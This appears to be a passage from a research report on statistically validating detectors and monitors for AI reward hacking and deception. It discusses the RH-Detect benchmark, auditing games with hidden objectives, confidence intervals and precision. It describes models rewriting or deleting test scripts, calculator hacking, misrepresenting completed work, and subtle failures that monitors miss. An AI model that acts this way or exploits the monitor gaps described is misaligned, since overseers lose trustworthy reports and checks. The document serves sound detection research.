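Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Some studies recruited sick patients and a separate control group, while others tested the mix of patients a clinic would normally see. The diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high in studies with separate groups (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). In a 2006 analysis of 487 studies, the ratio was 4.9 times as high in those that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37 because only five studies had used that design.

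A hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 75% at a false-positive rate of 5% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 3 × 19 = 57. If the test cases had inflated this ratio threefold, the true ratio would be 19, corresponding to a sensitivity of 50% at the same false-positive rate. With the 4.9-fold inflation, the sensitivity would be 38%. Both inflation factors come from medicine, so they show how large the problem can be but don't measure it for interpretability detectors.

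The 2006 analysis also found inflation of about 60% in studies that collected their data retrospectively, and about 50% in studies that did not enrol patients consecutively. Collections of natural failures usually have both features, because people assemble them afterwards from the cases they noticed.

Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the typical groups in such comparisons as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Very sick patients inflate sensitivity, and very healthy controls make the false-positive rate look too low. They note that the same problem affects AI systems that read medical scans, because a comparison of clear-cut groups leaves out conditions that resemble the disease. For a reward-hacking detector, the equivalent of such a condition is an agent that discusses a loophole but doesn't exploit it.

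Using healthy controls doesn't always make a test look better. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled studies of AI systems that look for a bone disease in scans. Sensitivity was 89% in eight studies with healthy controls and 95% in four studies whose controls had other diseases. The false-positive rate was also slightly higher with healthy controls. With so few studies, other differences between them could explain these results. Still, a validator can't correct a detector's score just by dividing its odds ratio by three.

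The way AI failures come to be documented has a close parallel in policing. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews research on whether trained officers can recognise people who have taken drugs. In a laboratory study, officers were worse at spotting people given a lower dose of a drug than people given a higher dose. In a field study, the subjects were drivers other officers had already arrested as impaired. The review calls this "forensic spectrum bias", because the researchers tested the method on people preselected as clearly guilty. AI incidents usually enter the public record similarly, after someone has established that the model misbehaved.

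### How the mix of cases determines sensitivity

A detector's overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities on different types of failure, weighted by how common each type is:

overall sensitivity = Σ (share of type i × sensitivity on type i)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of overt failures, which a careful reader would recognise from the transcript, and 30% of subtle ones, which the same reader would miss. Its overall sensitivity is 88.5% if 90% of the failures are overt (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%), but 43% if only 20% are (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30%).

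| Share of failures that are overt | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 0% | 30% |

Readers can't work out the other figures from the 88.5% alone. If the report gives the sensitivity on each type of failure, they can weight those sensitivities by the shares they think apply to their own system.

Nobody knows what share of failures are subtle, because people often miss them. A search that finds 90% of overt failures and 10% of subtle ones will produce a collection that is 90% overt, even if the two types are equally common. A detector that catches 95% of overt failures and 30% of subtle ones would then catch 88.5% of the failures in the collection, but only 62.5% of all failures.

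If a collection contains no subtle failures, the detector's sensitivity to them could be anything from 0% to 100%. If half of all failures are overt and the detector catches 95% of those, its overall sensitivity is between 47.5% and 97.5%. Collecting more overt failures would make the 95% estimate more precise but would barely narrow this range.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases of each type resemble real cases of that type, but "overt" is a broad category. In *hacktrace*, the main activation detector did much worse on editable tests than on read-only ones, though a capable reader could have seen either kind of hack in the code.

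The same weighting applies to false positives. Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary runs and 20% of runs in which an agent discusses a loophole without using it. If runs of the second kind make up 5% of traffic and the rest are ordinary, the overall false-positive rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, nearly twice the rate on ordinary runs alone.

### Evidence from RH-Detect

A benchmark from October 2026 shows how much results can vary between sources of cases. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets related to reward hacking and tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. Each monitor read the task and the response, then estimated the probability that the response was a reward hack. The best monitor, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had a pooled AUROC of 0.962 and an average of 0.943 when each dataset counted equally.

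Two of the six datasets, TRACE and METR's MALT, contain runs in which an agent uses tools over many turns. Five of the six monitors scored every dataset, but Grok 4.1 Fast became unavailable before the researchers could run it on MALT.

| Monitor | Accuracy, other four datasets | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | Change in sensitivity | AUROC, other four datasets | AUROC, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
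| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | −24.7 points | 0.978 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | −28.4 points | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | −25.9 points | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | −28.3 points | 0.913 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | −15.3 points | 0.805 | 0.871 |

On the agent datasets, the four strongest monitors lost 10.7 to 15.9 points of accuracy and 24.7 to 28.4 points of sensitivity. Accuracy fell less because it also counts benign responses, and the monitors kept most of their ability to pass those. For three of the four, the published figures imply a slightly lower false-positive rate on the agent datasets. AUROC also dropped, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 Nano's accuracy rose because it had raised many false alarms on the other datasets, but it too missed more hacks on MALT and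 TRACE.

Quan and colleagues call this comparison descriptive because the two groups of datasets differ in many ways. The agent runs are longer, have a different format, and involve different tasks and kinds of hack. Different people also labelled them, using different methods. The benchmark inherits its labels from the original datasets, so a dataset with more labelling errors would look harder even if its hacks were equally easy to spot. The comparison may also understate the gap, because the researchers excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed about a quarter of the MALT cases.

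The comparison also doesn't show that natural failures are harder to detect than arranged ones. The hacks in TRACE came from prompts, and the MALT cases mix unprompted behaviour with sabotage that METR had requested. Of the six datasets, only Countdown-Code consists entirely of unprompted responses. In it, a model solving arithmetic puzzles could rewrite the script that checked its answers. The four strongest monitors classified 98% to 100% of these responses correctly. But the hacks were overt, since in every one the model had removed a particular check from the script.

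RH-Detect did not test probes, so it cannot show whether a detector that reads activations would lose as much performance on agent runs. Kramár and colleagues found that long transcripts were difficult for probes on Gemini too. Running probes on the same cases would be difficult for an outsider because, apart from MALT, which covers many models, the only dataset written by a model with public weights is a set of 100 responses from GPT-OSS-20B.

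Another of the paper's experiments is more relevant to probes because it involves training on labelled examples. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to answer yes or no to whether a response was a hack. When the test responses came from the same six datasets as the training data, its AUROC was 0.997. When they trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, the average was 0.895. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the first pools the datasets and the second averages over them. But training made the model worse on one dataset, School of Reward Hacks, where its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

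A probe can learn a dataset's templates and formatting along with the behaviour, and a random split puts the same templates in the training and test data. Its builders should therefore test it on whole held-out datasets before claiming that it will work on failures from a new source.

### The objection that documented failures are the visible ones

A failure gets into a collection because somebody noticed it, usually from something the model wrote or did. Developers want interpretability detectors mainly to catch failures that nobody would notice that way. Smith and colleagues report a common argument that only interpretability can help with strategic deception, since a sufficiently capable schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest model. A model that understands its situation might also deliberately undermine the behavioural tests that work for failures such as sycophancy. If this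 is right, documented failures come from a different population than the ones a detector must catch, and collecting more of them will not help.

The problem may also get worse over time, because developers change their models in response to the failures they find. If they train away the overt failures and leave the subtle ones, overt failures will make up a smaller share of those that remain. The detector in the example above could then drop from 88.5% to 43%, even if the detector itself stayed the same.

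Several documented failures escaped notice at first. OpenAI found some forms of cheating only when it reviewed old training runs, and a monitor missed the agent in MALT that slowed down the scorer's clock. A validator can record which people and monitors missed each case at the time, then report the detector's sensitivity on the missed cases separately. These cases are the closest available substitute for failures that remain hidden, but they are not a fair sample of them because each one was eventually found.

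A second reply is that failing an easy test is informative even when passing it is not. Suppose a detector that works on subtle failures would catch 95% of overt ones, while a detector that is useless on subtle failures would catch 80%. Catching an overt failure multiplies the odds that the detector works on subtle failures by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while missing one divides those odds by 0.20/0.05, or 4. It can therefore take far fewer documented failures to rule out a bad detector than to confirm a good one.

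This reasoning holds only if a detector that catches subtle failures will also catch overt ones. That is plausible for a probe meant to detect tampering with tests, but much less so for one meant to detect concealment, because an agent that cheats openly conceals nothing and the probe should not flag it. Before counting a miss against a detector, the validator has to establish that the case contains what the detector is meant to find.

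The third reply is that a validator can test the detector with the visible evidence withheld. The simplest way is to mark the earliest point where a reader could tell something was wrong and score only the activations before it. The validator also has to cut the benign runs at similar points, or the detector could separate the groups by length. As in the blinded test described earlier, a reader should attempt the same task from the shortened transcripts alone, to show whether the detector found something not visible in the text.

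Removing the model's written reasoning would usually withhold too little of the evidence. Quan and colleagues removed it from the input to their text monitors on 800 responses, none of them from MALT. Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell only from 0.977 to 0.950, and GPT-5 Nano's stayed at 0.816, so most of the evidence these monitors needed was apparently in the answers and actions. Deleting suspicious passages from the middle of a transcript would cause the same replay problem as the edited runs in MALT.

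The test with withheld evidence also has limits. If a model decides to cheat only when it acts, its earlier activations may contain nothing to detect, so a detector that finds nothing before the cut has not necessarily failed. Even when the detector succeeds, it has been tested on a model that went on to misbehave openly, and a model trying to hide its behaviour may represent its plans differently.

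### Constructed failures and the auditing game

Researchers can also build hidden failures themselves. In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers gave a version of Claude a hidden objective, which was to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers. The model in the natural-language autoencoder study described earlier had the same kind of objective. Four teams of investigators who did not know the objective then examined the version of Claude, and three identified it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs. The fourth could only converse with the model.

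The game avoids two problems with natural cases. The researchers knew which objective they had trained into the model, so they could check answers without interpreting an ambiguous transcript. The objective was also hard to find through ordinary conversation, so the game resembles the situation in which developers would need interpretability more closely than most documented failures do.

All four audits examined the same model with the same hidden objective, so the three successes are not independent cases. The successful teams also had access to the training data, which gave them another way to find the objective, so their success does not measure the value of SAEs alone.

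The bigger doubt is whether the failure is realistic, because the model had read documents that explicitly described the scoring systems' biases. It may therefore have represented those biases as a distinct topic that an auditor could find. A model that learns the same behaviour because training happens to reward it might have no such representation. *AuditBench* offers a partial check because it uses documents to instil behaviours in some models and example conversations to instil the same behaviours in others. If a detector works on only one of these groups, there is little reason to expect it to work on natural failures.

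Smith and colleagues doubt that deliberately constructing a failure settles what kind of failure it is. They discuss models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Such a model might be strategically deceiving its users, or it might be carrying out a conditioned reflex, as later work on those models suggests. They think a fine-tuned model's motives are about as hard to work out as any other model's. The researchers know which behaviour they trained, but not necessarily what the model believes or intends.

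Constructed failures do allow researchers to vary one property at a time, much as the drug study varied the dose. They could build an overt and a subtle version of the same failure and measure how much sensitivity the detector loses. With natural overt failures as well, a validator might try to estimate the missing figure for natural subtle ones. In an invented example, the measurements are as follows:

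| | Constructed failures | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | 95% | 80% |
| Subtle | 60% | Not measured |

On constructed failures, sensitivity falls by 35 points, from 95% for overt failures to 60% for subtle ones. The same fall from the 80% sensitivity on natural overt failures would give 45% on natural subtle ones. One could equally compare the odds of detection, which fall from 19 to 1.5 on constructed failures, a factor of 12.7. Dividing the natural odds of 4 by the same factor gives 0.32, or a sensitivity of 24%. The data give no reason to prefer either calculation, and both assume that subtlety makes detection harder to the same extent for natural and constructed failures. The estimates are useful for planning, but they can't replace measuring sensitivity on natural subtle failures.

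### Which groups of cases to report separately

A validation report should give sensitivity separately for groups of cases, called strata, that are likely to differ in difficulty. The validator should assign every case to its strata before seeing the detector's scores, because afterwards it would be tempting to decide that the missed cases were the unusual ones.

| Property | Possible strata | What to watch for |
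|---|---|---|
| Overtness | The model admits the failure in its answer; only its reasoning reveals it; only its code or actions do; only a hidden test or an outside log does | The detector may catch only failures that a text monitor would catch anyway |
| Severity | No effect on the result; a wrong or misleading result; harm outside the task | A high average can hide misses on the few cases that matter most |
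| Origin | Natural, elicited or constructed, with the method of discovery | The detector may respond to the prompt or training data that produced the failure |
| Model generation | The version the detector was built on; a later version; a different model | Newer models may fail in new ways, and the detector may not transfer |
| Task | Single answers or agent runs, with their length, tools and subject | Sensitivity may fall on long runs, as it did for the text monitors in RH-Detect |

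Overtness is the hardest of these to judge, because a failure seems obvious to anyone who already knows about it. One solution is to run several text monitors on every case and count how many flag it. A case is overt if all of them flag it. The cases that none of them flag are the best available test of whether activations can help catch failures that text monitors miss.

Severity needs its own row because overt failures are not necessarily severe. In medicine, severe disease is usually easier to detect than mild disease, but this pattern may not hold for AI, where a serious failure can be well hidden and a minor one obvious. In EvilGenie, for example, Gemini openly deleted test scripts after solving the problem correctly, which did little harm.

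Datasets of known failures go out of date quickly as new models are released. The newest model that RH-Detect names as a source of its tested responses is Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. A detector's results on those responses may not predict how well it catches cheating by a later model, particularly if that model's developer has already trained away the hacks that appear in public datasets.

No existing collection can fill every combination of these strata. Three levels for each of the five properties would give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, more than twice the number of natural reward hacks in MALT. A validator could more realistically show overtness against origin in one table and report the other properties one at a time, with the number of cases beside each percentage. The validator should mark combinations that have no cases "not tested", so that readers do not apply the overall figure to them.

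## How much a small number of cases can show

Natural failures are scarce, and dividing them by type leaves even fewer in each group. If a detector catches nine of the ten failures in a group, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 99%. A confidence interval shows this range, provided the validator counts the cases correctly. How useful a given sensitivity is depends on how common failures are.

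### Exact intervals for sensitivity

Suppose a detector catches 18 of 20 failures, a measured sensitivity of 90%. A detector with a true sensitivity of 70% would do at least this well about 4% of the time, so the result doesn't rule it out. The exact method, also called the Clopper-Pearson method, finds the range of true sensitivities that are compatible with the result. The lower limit, L, and the upper limit, U, satisfy

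P(18 or more caught, if the sensitivity is L) = 0.025

P(18 or fewer caught, if the sensitivity is U) = 0.025

The solutions are a lower limit of 68% and an upper limit of 99%. When a detector catches all n failures, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit L satisfies Lⁿ = 0.025.

| Failures caught | Measured sensitivity | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
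| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

A developer who wants to claim a sensitivity of at least 95% needs only a lower limit and can put the whole 5% error on that side. The detector must then catch all of 59 cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If it misses one, the developer needs 93 cases in total, and if it misses two, 124, which is more than the 103 natural reward hacks in MALT. Good detectors will often fail such a test, since one with a true sensitivity of 98% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 cases.

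Many papers report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the estimate's error is normally distributed. This gives 77% to 103% for 18 successes in 20 cases, and an interval of zero width for 10 in 10. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations and found that even with 100 questions, these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They prefer Wilson's method, which gives 70% to 97% for 18 in 20, or a Bayesian interval over exact intervals, which tend to be wider than necessary. For a safety claim, though, a slightly too wide interval is better than one that is too narrow.

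*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. This is a sensible default for ordinary benchmarks, where more questions are easy to get. For natural failures it would discard useful evidence, because a detector that catches 5 out of 5 failures is unlikely to have a sensitivity below 48%.

### Why related cases count for less

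These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If an agent hacks one task ten times in much the same way, a detector that catches the first hack will probably catch the other nine. The usual correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of cases, m is the number per task, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on the same task. ρ is 0 if hacks on the same task are no more alike than hacks on different tasks, and 1 if the detector always catches all of a task's hacks or none of them. With 100 hacks, ten per task, and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 100/5.5, or about 18. If the detector catches 90 of the 100, the interval is therefore about 67% to 99%, not 82% to 95%. With perfect correlation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out, each group counts as a single observation.

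Real values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ for language models' scores on two benchmarks. It was 0.74 for maths problems generated from shared templates and about 0.037 for programming tasks from shared code repositories. With ten cases per group, 100 cases would be equivalent to about 13 independent cases at the first value and 75 at the second. Neither value comes from a detector, so a validator can't simply adopt one of them.

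Ignoring the correlation within groups can make confidence intervals far too narrow. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from only ten templates, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score just 51% of the time. A common remedy is to compute the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole groups, but this fails when there are few groups. With 40 programming tasks from two repositories, these intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Taking the intervals that assume independence and widening them with a ρ estimated from ten other systems' results raised coverage to about 95%, with either one repository or two.

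Someone validating a detector on hacks from only a few tasks could likewise estimate ρ from another detector's results. The *hacktrace* data would be a good source for contest programming because it has many hacks on the same problems. The correction could matter for that study's test under a neutral prompt, in which the main detector caught 27 of 37 hacks from 10 problems. If ρ were 0.5, those 37 hacks would count as about 16 independent ones, and the interval for the detection rate would widen from 57%–85% to about 48%–89%. The formula assumes groups of equal size, and uneven groups usually reduce the effective number further.

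### Counting agents, incidents and models

Whether to count agents or incidents depends on the claim. About 700 agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could measure what share of them a probe would have flagged by running it on all the transcripts, and would not need a confidence interval. But it has only one incident from which to predict what share of future incidents the probe would catch. If ρ is the correlation between results for agents in the same incident, the effective number of independent cases is 700/(1 + 699ρ), which is 2 if ρ is 0.5 and about 10 if ρ is 0.1. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ however many agents take part, and OpenAI cannot estimate ρ from a single incident.

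Detecting an incident is also easier than detecting an individual attacker, because one flagged agent may be enough to raise the alarm. A probe that independently flagged each attacker with a probability of only 1% would flag at least one of 700 attackers 99.9% of the time. But a false-positive rate of 1% would also produce about 200 flags in a harmless run with 20,000 agents. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a probe for calls in which an agent leaks information, reports a similar problem. The probe's flags cluster in episodes, so the false-positive rate per call doesn't show how many episodes a monitor would halt. The paper recommends setting the threshold per episode if a flag will stop the agent.

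The April 2025 GPT-4o update is also a single case if the claim is about catching bad updates. If a detector had flagged the update, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detector's sensitivity would run from 2.5% to 100%.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI faced the same limit with a text-based audit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model rewrite the last response, and searched the results for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the result rests on one kind of misbehaviour. They call it "limited positive evidence about sensitivity" and note that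 the behaviour was relatively common.

### What a clean result shows

A developer who audits a model and finds nothing wants to know how likely it is that the model has a flaw anyway. This depends on the chance of a flaw before the audit, p, as well as on the audit's sensitivity, s, and its false-positive rate, f:

chance of a flaw after a clean result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 100 of 1,000 models have a flaw, an audit with a sensitivity of 68% and a false-positive rate of 5% misses 32 of the flawed models and clears 855 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 887 models with a clean result, 32 (3.6%) have a flaw.

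| Sensitivity | Chance of a flaw after a clean result (10% before) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% |
| 68% | 3.6% |
| 43% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 2.5% | 10.2% |

The first two sensitivities both lie within the interval for 18 hits out of 20, but the chance of a remaining flaw differs by a factor of 15. At 43%, the sensitivity in the earlier example where most failures were subtle, a clean result removes little more than a third of the risk. The last row uses the lower limit of the interval for one hit out of one. At that sensitivity, a clean result slightly raises the chance of a flaw, because the audit would flag sound models more often than flawed ones.

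The lower limit is a pessimistic assumption. A Bayesian calculation instead averages over all possible sensitivities. If every sensitivity from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the test, catching 18 of 20 flaws gives an average sensitivity of 19/22, or 86%, and a clean result then leaves a 1.6% chance of a flaw. For an audit that was tested on one flaw and caught it, the chance is 3.8%. Most of the reassurance in that figure comes from the starting assumption, because the same calculation gives 5.5% for an audit that nobody has tested.

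Even with a large sample, what an audit can rule out depends on its sensitivity. Williams and colleagues also audited about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. By their calculation, this rules out any new kind that occurs in more than 0.00286% of responses, or about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples on average. But the calculation assumes that the audit finds every kind of misbehaviour with at least ten examples in the sample, and the main evidence for this is the single success with calculator hacking.

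### False alarms when failures are rare

The share of flags that are correct is called precision. With p now standing for the share of interactions that are failures, the formula is

precision = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose one interaction in 100,000 is a failure, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 interactions, it will raise an average of 0.9 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct.

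Williams and colleagues published misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, as measured by a model that graded the responses. The table uses some of these rates to show the precision a detector with 90% sensitivity would have.

| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 responses | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rare failure | 1 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
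| Claiming to work in the background | 8.3 | 0.7% | 7% |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 3% | 24% |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 259.1 | 19% | 70% |

Developers rarely know these rates before release. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), half of the predictions were within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual rate, but the prediction for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low. Because these rates are uncertain, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. Precision measured on a benchmark doesn't show what precision will be on real traffic, because failures are far more common in benchmarks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point about F1 scores and sets its thresholds using only benign traffic.

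If one transcript in 100,000 contains a failure, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0009% for half the flags to be correct. When a detector raises no false flags on n independent benign transcripts, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.0009% therefore requires about 333,000 benign transcripts with no false flags.

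Some detectors cannot reach such a low false-positive rate at any threshold. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 2% of benign transcripts, its false-positive rate is at least 2% unless it flags nothing. Text monitors that score from 0 to 10 are prone to this, and METR found that its monitors rarely used intermediate scores. Probes produce finer-grained scores, which makes a strict threshold easier to set.

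A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Kramár and colleagues used their probe's result for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. But in the one-in-100,000 example, a second check that confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones would leave 0.81 correct flags and 10 false ones, so only about one flag in 13 would be correct. A second check can also discard correct flags. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, requiring a low-compute text check to agree with the probe brought no detectable gain, because the text check missed most leaks at strict thresholds.

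### Getting more out of few cases

Companies could pool their cases. Five companies with 12 failures each would have 60, enough for a run of 59 hits. But a probe works only on the model it was built for, so pooling would test a shared method for building probes rather than any single probe. Results from the same company may also be correlated. If that correlation, ρ, were 0.2, the 60 cases would give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The companies would also have to agree on labels and disclose failures they might prefer to keep private.

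Public prompts could reduce the need to share private data. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats from 2023 and 2024. The predicted misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the simulation used OpenAI's own recent conversations. Several companies could run their models on these prompts and test their detectors on the failures that occur, although WildChat contains no long agent tasks.

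Hierarchical models make better use of small groups. They allow the detector's sensitivity to differ by task or type of failure, but treat these sensitivities as coming from a common distribution. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a model to stabilize the estimates for tasks with few questions, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies the same approach to evaluations with few trials. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model of this kind handled grouped data better than standard errors corrected for grouping.

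However, a hierarchical model can hide a real weakness in a detector. Suppose results on other failures suggest a sensitivity of about 80%, and the model gives this as much weight as ten cases. If the detector then catches one of four failures of a new type, the model's estimate for that type is (8 + 1)/(10 + 4), or 64%, although the measured figure is 25%. A report should therefore give the raw counts next to the model's estimates.

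A validator could also add constructed failures but count each as less than one case. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework that can reuse earlier evidence "when justified". It is hard to decide how much reuse is justified when, for example, a detector catches 14 of 20 natural failures and 190 of 200 constructed ones.

| Weight of each constructed case | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|
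| 0 | 14/20 = 70% |
| 0.1 | 33/40 = 82.5% |
| 1 | 204/220 = 93% |

Even at a weight of 0.1, the constructed cases have as much influence as the natural ones. If the constructed cases are easier to detect, the lower weight reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The validator should choose the weight before seeing the results and always report the result at a weight of zero as well.

The most reliable remedy is to register detectors now and test them on failures that have not happened yet. Williams and colleagues similarly filed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on a public registry on 6 March 2026, before its release. They filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after improving their method but before looking at the outcomes. They later found two errors in their baselines that had both favoured their method. Correcting these errors raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047, which weakened the evidence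 that their method beat OpenAI's existing tests. They published all three sets of results, so readers can see how much the corrections mattered.

Registration slows validation. At two independent failures a month, collecting 59 would take about two and a half years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. A developer could instead register the full procedure for building the detector and apply that procedure to each new model, though the result would describe the procedure's average performance.

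### A reporting template

The template below describes an invented validation of a probe for test tampering by a coding agent. Reviewers found 60 hacks, five on each of 12 tasks, and the probe detected 48 of them. With a correlation of ρ = 0.25 between results on the same task, the effective sample size is 60/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 30. The confidence interval for the detection rate is therefore the exact interval for 24 hits out of 30.

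| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The probe flags runs in which this agent tampers with tests |
| Detector | Linear probe; weights, layer, pooling rule and threshold deposited with an outside party before anyone collected the test runs |
| Activations | Replayed through the exact model version that produced the runs |
| How the cases were found | People reviewed a random sample of 6,000 runs on 600 tasks without seeing the probe's scores |
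| Reference label | Attempted tampering, whether or not it worked: 60 hacks, 5,930 benign runs, 10 unclear |
| Origin | All natural; no prompt requested or permitted tampering |
| Correlation within tasks | 0.25 for hits and 0.05 for false flags, estimated from an earlier probe |
| Sensitivity | 48 of 60, or 80% (61% to 92%) |
| False-positive rate | 59 of 5,930, or 1.0% (0.7% to 1.4%) |
| Unclear cases | Probe flagged 5 of 10; sensitivity is 76% if all 10 count as hacks, and the false-positive rate is 1.1% if all count as benign |
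| Sensitivity by overtness | 44 of 50 hacks that a text monitor also flagged; 4 of 10 that no text monitor flagged (12% to 74%, without correcting for shared tasks) |
| Simple alternative | A script that compares test files caught 45 of 60; the probe caught 6 that the script missed, and the script caught 3 that the probe missed |
| Precision | 45% if 1% of runs are hacks, 7% if 0.1% are, 0.8% if 0.01% are |
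| Chance that an unflagged run is a hack | 0.2% if 1% of runs are hacks, or 0.4% at the lower limit for sensitivity |
| Other detectors tried on these cases | None |
| Not tested | Other models, constructed failures, hacks that leave the tests alone, and deliberate deception |
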